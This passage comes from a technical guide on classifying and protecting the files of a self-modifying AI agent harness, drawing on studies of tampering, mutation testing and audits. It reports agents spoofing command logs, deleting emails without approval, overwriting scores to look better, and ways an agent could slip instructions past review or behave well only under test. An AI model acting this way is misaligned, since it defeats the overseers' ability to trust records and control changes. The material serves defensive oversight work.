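| `tool_schemas.json` | Human-reviewed | 4 | Tests can check the format but may not reveal a misleading description |
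| `requirements.lock` | Human-reviewed | 4 | A malicious package can pass every test |
| `build.sh` | Human-reviewed | 4 | Could build one program for the tests and another for users |
| `context_builder.py` | Test-gated | 5 | Tests can check which text reaches the model |
| `compactor.py` | Test-gated | 5 | Tests can count the restrictions that survive |
| `agent_loop.py` | Test-gated | 5 | Most faults cause failed or endless runs, and the checker still examines every tool call |
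| `ui_theme.css` | Free | 3 | Affects only appearance |

These levels rest on argument, since nobody has measured how often maintenance edits to each kind of file cause harm. There is some direct evidence for protecting the records. An independent investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, described by Gertler and colleagues, found that agents had shared ways to make the recorded commands differ from the ones that ran. The investigators found such spoofing, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They didn't establish that any agent had succeeded in altering earlier entries. Locking `logger.py` would not prevent this spoofing by itself, so the logger also has to record commands at the point where they run, as the checker does.

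Human reviewers have to do more than read the edit to `requirements.lock`, because a malicious release's version number looks like any other. They can check that the package matches the project's public code. The team can also enforce a waiting period before installing new releases. The malicious versions of `agent-framework` and LiteLLM each disappeared within an hour, so a one-day wait would have avoided both. It probably would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which went into two successive releases before Freund found it. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so someone needs the authority to waive it.

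Gertler and colleagues recommend that a harness's documentation list which parts may change, which may not, who can authorize a change, and what enforces the restriction. A team should add the authorizer and the enforcement mechanism to its table of levels. If nobody can name the mechanism for a file marked as locked, the file might not be locked.

### `compactor.py` and other disputable cases

`compactor.py` is the hardest file to classify. In Wang and colleagues' email experiment, the agent deleted emails without approval only after compaction, which seems reason enough for human review. The car industry's inheritance rule also supports a stricter level, because the compactor's summary and the system prompt end up in the same text, where each can weaken the other's effect.

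The argument for a test gate is that a test would probably judge the compactor better than a person would. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, switching between two existing summarization prompts roughly doubled the share of restrictions that survived. A reviewer reading the prompts could hardly have predicted that, but a test can measure it. A team can plant several hundred restrictions in long sessions and count how many survive. A fall from 90% to 80% would be much easier to detect than a small change in the agent's conduct. ZVEI accepts detecting interference as an alternative to preventing it, provided the system can limit the effects in time.

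However, a count of surviving restrictions would miss a summary that kept every restriction but misstated the task. An optimizer might also learn to preserve sentences that resemble the test cases and drop the rest, so the team has to keep the cases hidden and vary them.

The compactor should move up to human review if the team has no such test, or if the agent can do lasting harm without approval, such as by deleting email or publishing code. A test gate is easier to justify when the agent works on a copy of a repository and a person reviews the result before anyone uses it.

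An agent could avoid the review of `system_prompt.md` by writing a new instruction into `context_builder.py`, which would then add it to every model call. The test for `context_builder.py` needs to assemble sample inputs and reject any sentence that doesn't come from an approved file, the user, the model or a tool. An agent could still write code that behaves well only during tests, so a team worried about hidden aims should also review this file by hand.

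Other entries could also change level:

| Entry | Level above | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_loop.py` | Test-gated | Locked, if any tool call can run without the checker |
| `tool_schemas.json` | Human-reviewed | Locked, if the permission rules depend on its tool names |
| `model_routes.yaml` | Human-reviewed | Locked, if the safety argument covers only one model; test-gated, if the agent can choose only among models already tested in this harness |
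| `system_prompt.md` | Human-reviewed | Locked, if the safety argument relies on its exact wording |
| `log_schema.json` | Locked | Human-reviewed, if a program ensures that the agent can only add fields |
| `safety_tests/` | Locked | Human-reviewed for new tests, if the existing ones stay locked |
| `ui_theme.css` | Free | Locked, if it styles approval warnings |

### The cost of review

Suppose agents make 200 edits a month to the sample repository, and a person spends 15 minutes on each edit that requires human review. All figures in this calculation are invented. The table compares the four levels with a policy of reviewing everything except the free file.

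| Level | Edits per month | Hours if people review all but the free file | Hours with four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Human-reviewed | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Test-gated | 130 | 32.5 | 0 |
| Free | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 45 | 12.5 |

The levels save 32.5 hours a month, all of it from the test-gated files. They also cut reviews from about nine per working day to two or three, which should make it easier to read each edit carefully.

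If 30 of the test-gated edits were to `compactor.py`, moving that file to human review would add 7.5 hours. If one test-gated edit in ten failed its tests and needed a person to investigate, that would add another 3.25 hours. Rejected edits could add far more time. If reviewers rejected as large a share of attempts as Ouroboros's reviewers recently did, the two totals would rise to about 123 and 34 hours. The table leaves out the time it takes to write and maintain the tests.

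Whether the review time saved is worth the risk depends on how often the tests miss a seriously harmful edit. Suppose they miss one in every 1,000 edits, and a reviewer would notice half of those. Reading 1,000 edits takes 250 hours, so preventing one harmful edit takes 500 hours of review. That is reasonable for preventing a leak of customer data, but not for preventing one afternoon of wasted computing. If the tests missed one in 100, it would take only 50 hours. Since nobody knows the true rate, a team should use test gates mainly for files whose worst likely effects are tolerable.

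### Splitting a file that mixes levels

A file needs the level of its most sensitive line, so one setting can put hundreds of harmless lines behind a lock. Suppose `agent_loop.py` contains the code that parses tool calls and also a line that stops each run after 12 of them. The line is an enforced limit, so the first question would lock the whole file. The team can keep the rest test-gated by splitting it:

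1. Create a locked file, `run_limits.yaml`, and put the limit of 12 there.
2. Have the checker count the tool calls and refuse any beyond the limit.
3. Make sure the checker ignores any limit in `agent_loop.py`.
4. Test the split by setting the limit in `agent_loop.py` to a million and confirming that the checker still refuses the thirteenth call.

The third step is essential because without it the agent could put the setting back in the editable file. The checker's count wouldn't stop a loop that called the model repeatedly without using tools. To prevent that, the team would need a separate spending limit at the point where model calls leave the harness.

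The same method works for several other files:

| Mixed file | Part that needs a stricter level | Part that can keep a looser one |
|---|---|---|
| `compactor.py` | Copying users' restrictions into a list (locked) | Summarizing everything else (test-gated) |
| `permission_check.py` | Deciding whether a call may run (locked) | The wording of refusal messages (human-reviewed) |
| `model_routes.yaml` | The list of permitted models (locked) | The choice among them for each task (test-gated) |

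Refusal messages can't be classified as free, because the model reads them. If a message refusing a deletion suggested trying it from the command line, it would encourage the agent to look for gaps in the rules.

Splitting takes work, and ZVEI cautions that older software often mixes safety-related and ordinary functions so closely that separating them requires a redesign. Splitting also works poorly for text that the model reads together, because nothing prevents one file from interfering with another once both are in the model's input. Suppose a team moves the rules about deleting files into a reviewed `restrictions.md` and leaves advice about tone in a test-gated `style.md`. The agent could then add "Be decisive and don't bother the user with questions" to `style.md`, which might weaken the rule about asking before deleting.

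The team can avoid this by replacing the free text in `style.md` with a few settings, such as length and formality, each with a fixed list of values. Code then turns each value into a sentence that a person has already reviewed. The agent can freely change `length: long` to `length: short`, but it can't use the file to write a new instruction.

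## Checking the classification and keeping it current

The levels for the sixteen entries rest on argument, so a team should try to prove some of them wrong. The permission check may read an unlocked file that nobody noticed, or the tests for `compactor.py` may miss most bad edits. Deliberately damaging a copy of the harness can expose such mistakes before an agent's edits do.

### Breaking one part at a time

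The most direct test is to change or remove one unlocked part, rerun the safety tests and check whether a protected property fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls removing one component an ablation and warns that everything else has to stay fixed, including the model, token budget and scoring. If a team replaces the compactor and the model in the same week, it can't tell which caused a new failure.

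An overall score can hide the specific failure that a part should prevent, so it helps to count that failure separately. The agent in *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) had a check that blocked invalid or pointless actions before they ran. The error it guarded against appeared in none of 241 tasks with the check and in 30 without it.

A team can test `agent_loop.py` by replacing it with a hostile version that calls tools directly, floods the checker with requests and sends malformed tool calls. Removing the file would teach the team less, because nothing runs without it. If any tool runs without permission during the test, the file needs to be locked until someone repairs the barrier that should have stopped the call. The test doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but it covers only the attacks the tester thought of.

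Files that act through the model are harder to test, because the harmful behavior may be rare. If an edit to `system_prompt.md` causes a dangerous action once in 1,000 runs, a test of 200 runs will miss it about 82% of the time. Testing the right situations can help more than adding runs. In the email experiment on compaction, the agent deleted emails only after the harness had shortened its history, so a suite of short sessions would have made the compactor look harmless.

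### Parts that cover for each other

Testing one part at a time can also fail when two parts do the same job. Suppose the system prompt and the description of the deletion tool both tell the agent to ask before deleting. Removing either one changes nothing because the other still works. Each removal therefore looks harmless in testing, but an agent that later removes both will remove the safeguard.

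*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured this effect in GPT-2, a small, older language model. It examined a group of components in which some take over when others stop working. Disabling the whole group had almost twice the effect of the sum of disabling each component alone. Backups in a harness can hide each other's importance in the same way.

Harness edits can also interact. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), edits from HyperAgents scored 6.3 points lower together in one harness, and 6.6 points lower in another, than their separate effects predicted. Edits from a different system showed no clear interaction. In one case in *Learning from Research* (2026), replacing a module with one that scored slightly lower on its own raised the full combination's score from 80.7% to 84.8%. These results measure task success, so they don't show how often interactions are dangerous.

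The nine unlocked entries in the sample repository form 36 pairs and 512 possible combinations, which is too many to test after every edit. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a design that tests 8 well-chosen combinations of four components instead of all 16. It separates each component's own effect from the effects of pairs, but it can't always identify which pair caused an interaction. A team with a small budget should start with parts that protect the same property, such as the two warnings about deletion.

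### Planting bad edits

Mutation testing inserts known faults into software and counts how many the tests catch. It is a good check on the test-gated files, because their classification depends on the quality of their tests. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the method to an agent's prompts, tools, model and context. The tests should still pass after a harmless rewording of the prompt but fail when an instruction is removed.

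In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted 1,084 edits, one at a time, in ten systems of cooperating agents and ran the agents 29,601 times. Of these edits, 177 could lead an agent to use a forbidden tool. Tests modeled on a developer's quick checks caught 55.9% of the 177, and tests modeled on task-success benchmarks caught 50.3%. A larger suite that tried every forbidden tool necessarily caught them all, because the researchers counted only the edits that such tests could reveal.

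Ordinary tests missed so many of these edits because an agent seldom tries a forbidden tool, even after an edit allows it. Edits that removed a restriction were the hardest to detect, and ordinary test suites caught only 19% to 28% of them. In this experiment, these edits caused no immediate violation because they did not make the tool available. But if a later edit made the tool available, the restriction would no longer be there to block it.

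Safety tests have to attempt the forbidden action. A team can then submit planted edits to `compactor.py`, `context_builder.py` and `agent_loop.py` through the normal test gate. If an edit that would do serious harm passes, the file it changes should move to human review. The team can test its reviewers the same way, as long as it withdraws each planted edit before it takes effect.

A good score on planted edits is still limited evidence, because the planted faults are only those somebody thought of, and both studies changed one thing at a time. An optimizer also keeps whichever edits pass, so the edits that reach the harness will tend to be harder to catch than the planted ones.

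### How little harness code is tested

Most existing test suites would need a lot of work before they could serve as gates. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten widely used open-source agents, concentrating on the harness code that depends on the model's output. On average, the projects' tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code and 41% of its branches (the alternative paths at each decision). When the researchers planted faults there, the tests caught 33.6% of them.

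Results varied widely between projects. Tests caught 70.9% of the planted faults in Kimi Code but only 3.6% in RD-Agent. Kimi Code's developers had written reusable tools that imitate model replies and tool results, which made it easier to test unusual situations. Low coverage is therefore avoidable in agent software.

Xiong and colleagues also classified 700 decision points by purpose. Of the 30 that enforced a policy, the tests covered every outcome for only 15. Coverage was even lower in the code that coordinates the agent's steps, where the tests covered every outcome at 14% of decision points. In the sample repository, this coordination code is in `agent_loop.py`, one of the test-gated files.

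The researchers then built a tool that writes tests for harness code. It found 122 bugs in the agents' current versions, 88 of them new. On a set of 250 past bugs, its tests caught 43, while the best competing tool caught 2. Automatically written tests can therefore improve a gate considerably but still miss most faults.

Shah and Kathrotia also describe checking during testing that the edited lines run. Otherwise, an edit can pass because no test ran the changed code. Code that never runs in a test may still handle a rare emergency, so deleting it automatically could remove a safeguard.

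### Recording which files a check reads

A team can test its dependency map by recording every file that the permission checker opens while the safety tests run. On Linux, tools such as `strace` can do this without any changes to the checker. The team then compares the recorded files with its list of locked files. If the checker reads an unlocked file, the team needs to lock the file, stop the checker from reading it, or show that its contents can't affect the checker's decisions.

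This method finds links that a search of the source code would miss. For example, a recording would have included the startup file in the compromised `agent-framework` package because Python opened it.

The recording covers only what happened during those runs. If the checker reads a backup set of rules only when the main file is damaged, the backup won't appear in the recording unless a test damages the main file. Network messages don't appear as opened files. The build needs its own recording, because files used only then can still change the finished program, as the malicious test samples in xz changed a library that never opened them when it ran. A list of opened files also doesn't show influence through the model. The checker never opens `system_prompt.md`, but the prompt shapes the requests the checker receives.

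### Asking a model to audit the edits

Another way to check the boundary is to read the edits that agents have already made and look for harm that the gates let through. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) tests whether language models can find such harm. The paper defines "harness tampering" as edits that make an agent look better without making it more capable, or that violate requirements such as accurate records. In its example, two lines in a large and mostly useful change overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it.

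They classify each case by the part of the improvement process it affects. There are five functional roles:

- Execution sets up and runs a version of the agent.
- Evaluation turns its output into scores or judgments.
- Selection decides which versions to accept or keep.
- Recording stores versions, results and decisions.
- Propagation supplies earlier versions, records or memories to later rounds.

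Each case also violates one of seven obligations. The examples below are invented.

| Obligation | What must be true | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | A grader rewards long answers as if they were correct |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The log shows a score of 1.0 when the agent earned 0.6 |
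| Procedural integrity | A computation or decision follows the required procedure | The program skips the held-out tests |
| Authorization and access boundaries | Actions stay within permitted limits | The agent reads the hidden answers |
| Protected artifact and state integrity | Protected objects keep their required contents | An edit weakens a safety test |
| Provenance and source attribution | Each item has the correct source and version | An old version's score appears under a new version's name |
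| Required-set completeness | Nothing required is missing | The average leaves out the failed tasks |

Under this scheme, the overwritten accuracy is a failure of representational fidelity in the recording role. The labels depend on what an edit does, not on what the agent intended, so an honest mistake can count as tampering. The scheme is best at describing damage to grades and records, but deleting "Ask before deleting files you did not create" from a prompt doesn't clearly violate any of its seven obligations. An auditor using it might let that edit pass.

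To build a benchmark, Wang and colleagues took real harness changes from HyperAgents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches for better agent workflows. They had OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol add one to five pairs of edits to each change. The edits in each pair had the same location and apparent purpose, but only one violated an obligation. Sol wrote both, so an auditor couldn't identify the bad one just by recognizing Sol's style.

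The benchmark has 1,765 classification samples, in which the auditor judges specific lines. It also has 1,801 localization samples, which are closer to a reviewer's work because the auditor has to find the bad lines itself.

| Auditor | Correct classifications | Planted bad edits located | Planted harmless edits flagged | Cost of the localization test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $169 |
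| GPT 5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 89.1% | 79.0% | 6.2% | $93 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 83.6% | 59.8% | 3.2% | $120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 7.4% | $69 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $15 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for this task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $4 |
| Random guessing | 49.6% | 7.6% | 8.5% | None |

Counting the bad edits an auditor finds isn't enough to judge it. Training made Qwen, a small model, flag almost everything, including four-fifths of the harmless edits. Claude Opus 5 was much more selective, but it would still raise about 19 false alarms in a month with 200 harmless edits. In the classification test, it also identified the correct obligation for only about half of the bad edits, so a person would often have to work out what was wrong.

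### Findings in real runs

Wang and colleagues then used Luna, the cheapest of the accurate auditors, to examine published records from five systems. Two of these have not been discussed yet. ADAS designs agents by writing their code, and ScientistOne is a research agent that changes its workspace and shared settings but doesn't develop its own harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration |
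|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

The type of problem varied by system. Evaluation accounted for 59% of the findings in HyperAgents. Execution was the most common role in ADAS (42%) and ScientistOne (41%), and recording accounted for 30% of the findings in the Darwin Gödel Machine. An audit that looked only at graders would therefore miss many problems in some systems.

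Many findings also lasted. The final best agent carried an average of 5.2 of them in HyperAgents and 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Some dated from the first ten iterations and were still present at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations, so selection by score evidently didn't remove them.

All these figures depend on the judgment of one model, Luna. If Luna flagged ordinary harmless edits as often as it flagged the benchmark's harmless edits, an iteration with three harmless edits would have an 18% chance of a false finding, which is nearly AFlow's entire rate. It would take about 29 harmless edits per iteration for false alarms alone to produce ADAS's rate. False alarms may be rarer in practice, because the benchmark's harmless edits closely resembled bad ones. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted bad edits, which would make the reported rates too low.

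A consistent misjudgment would be harder to detect because running Luna again would produce the same error. For example, Luna might treat a common, legitimate design as tampering. Luna also belongs to the same family as Sol, which wrote the planted edits, so the two may have learned similar criteria for tampering. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of Luna's predictions by hand, but a second audit of the real runs by another developer's model would be a better test. For now, the results are good evidence that suspicious edits occur in all five systems, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

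### When a passed test expires

Even an accurate test covers only the conditions it was run under. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when those conditions change. In the study, language models repeatedly rewrote small programs that check whether an action is authorized. The models could make the programs more efficient but had to keep them correct.

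A cautious version of such a program asks the authorization service before every action. Another version stores the answer and asks again only when the version number of the user's access token, a digital pass, changes. The program that stored answers passed every test at first. The researchers then introduced delegated permission, in which one grant of access depends on another. Revoking the original grant now ended the delegated permission without changing the token's version number, so the program kept acting on an outdated answer. A second rule change, which made access depend on how sensitive a resource was, had a similar effect.

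Three models each produced 24 program histories, with four rounds of edits before the rules changed. After the change, 22 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 24 edited programs became unsafe, although they had passed every earlier test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs more often refused work that was still permitted, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. All 72 original programs also stayed correct because they still queried the service every time.

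Most of the unsafe programs were easy to repair. Whether they stayed in use depended on which test results the system consulted. In some versions of the experiment, the system kept an archive of earlier programs and chose from it both the program to edit next and the one to run.

| Results used to choose what to edit | Results used to choose what to run | Unsafe at the end, out of 72 | Fully correct at the end |
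|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 22 | 32 |
| Current | Old | 22 | 32 |
| Old | Current | 0 | 72 |
| Current | Current | 0 | 72 |

Retesting the program that runs removed the danger, but retesting only the program that supplied the next edit did not make users safer. The last two rows use the main test suite. On new combinations of events, two programs were still unsafe when the system used old results to choose what to edit.

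Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, an open-source system that evolves programs. In 22 of 48 histories, old scores kept an unsafe program in use through the 100th round of edits, although every affected archive contained a correct program. In one history, the system kept running a program from round 3 because its old score was high. That program scored zero under the new rules, and the archive already contained correct programs from rounds 9 and 13. As soon as the researchers updated the scores, the system chose the program from round 13.

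Detecting a failure doesn't necessarily stop it. If the current program and every proposed replacement fail the tests, many systems reject the proposals and keep the current program running. This happened 14 times in a comparison with GPT and Sonnet. In all 14 cases, keeping the current program left it unsafe, while returning to the correct original restored safety.

Returning to an earlier version is safe only if that version passes the current tests. In one experiment, among the most recent programs that had passed the complete old tests, 20 of 72 were unsafe under the new rules and another 15 made other errors. Ouroboros carries this risk because it can restore a reviewed version without a new review. In another experiment, a new requirement made every stored program invalid, including the originals. The safe response was to pause until a repair passed. The repair took one round of edits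 in 23 of 24 histories and two in the other.

These were small authorization programs, and the researchers chose rule changes that would defeat a natural shortcut, so the 22 failures out of 24 are not an estimate of how often an ordinary policy change will break a harness. They do show that a component found harmless in testing may be harmless only under the conditions tested. The label for `context_builder.py`, for example, should list the harness version, model, permission rules and tests that supported it, and it should expire when one of them changes in a way that could affect the result. Retesting was practical in this experiment, where checking each program before use increased the number of test runs by 23%.

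### Small edits that add up

A series of edits can also make a label outdated, even if each edit passes its test. Gertler and colleagues describe this as progressive envelope degradation.

Suppose the test gate for `compactor.py` accepts any edit that lowers the share of user restrictions that survive compaction by no more than two percentage points. Ten edits could then lower the share from 90% to 70% while each passes the test. The Infinity Machine's thresholds have the same weakness. Comparing each edit with the last version a person approved would reveal the decline.

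Comparing files one at a time won't catch every harmful combination of edits. One edit might raise the turn limit, another might make the compactor run more often, and a third might remove a reminder about the user's restrictions. Each file could pass its own test while long sessions became much less safe. The team therefore needs to periodically run the full safety suite on the harness with all its accumulated edits, as well as the tests for whichever file changed last.

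To find out which edits combined to cause a failure, the team needs a history of the harness. Gertler and colleagues propose five records:

| Record | What it would contain for the sample repository |
|---|---|
| What ships at release | The approved version of all sixteen entries and the model |
| What may change | The protection levels, who can authorize a change and what enforces each level |
| Configuration at the start of a run | The files, settings and model actually in use |
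| Material changes during the run | Each edit that altered the harness |
| Configuration and outcome at the end | The final files and settings, and what the agent accomplished |

A change is material if it alters any of the eight harness components, the model, or the ability to keep and reverse changes. The record should show the old and new values, who requested and authorized the change, how long it was in effect, and whether anyone reversed it. It doesn't have to include every tool call.

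The records are useful only if an agent can't leave its own edits out of them. Gertler and colleagues recommend storing the records outside the agent's reach and verifying the recording program and the harness's initial state at startup. Regular checks of the sequence of entries can then reveal gaps. Current products may not provide all of this. In their illustrative entry for Claude Code, none of the three records for individual runs is built in, although logs and file comparisons allow a partial reconstruction of the changes.

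### When to classify again

Some changes should reopen the classification even if every test still passes:

| Event | Why an old level may be wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new file | It may contain rules or code from a locked file | Keep it locked until someone classifies it, and record which programs read it |
| A moved check | Files may have looser levels only because the check stood between them and a protected part | Reclassify those files and repeat the test with a hostile `agent_loop.py` |
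| A new tool | It may allow actions that no rule or test covers | Add tests that attempt forbidden uses, and reconsider the worst harm the agent could do |
| A new model | It may read the same prompt differently or fail in new ways | Rerun the tests of conduct and look for failures that the old model didn't have |
| A changed permission rule | Earlier test results may no longer apply | Retest the running harness and every version kept as a backup |

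The effects can reach files that nobody edited. If the agent gains a tool for sending email, for example, `compactor.py` should move from the test gate to human review, even though its code hasn't changed. Similarly, Shah and Kathrotia note that a new model can make older harness checks obsolete because it fails in different ways.

If each label lists the checks and conditions it relies on, a program can find the labels that a change affects, so the team doesn't have to repeat every test after every event. A new color in `ui_theme.css` would normally affect no other file's label, while a new model would affect every label that depends on how the agent behaves.

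Some changes don't appear in the repository. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the authorization service supplied the delegated permissions, so a program could become unsafe without an edit to any of its files. A label therefore needs an expiry date as well as a list of triggers. If the date passes without a new test, the file should go back to a stricter level until someone runs one.
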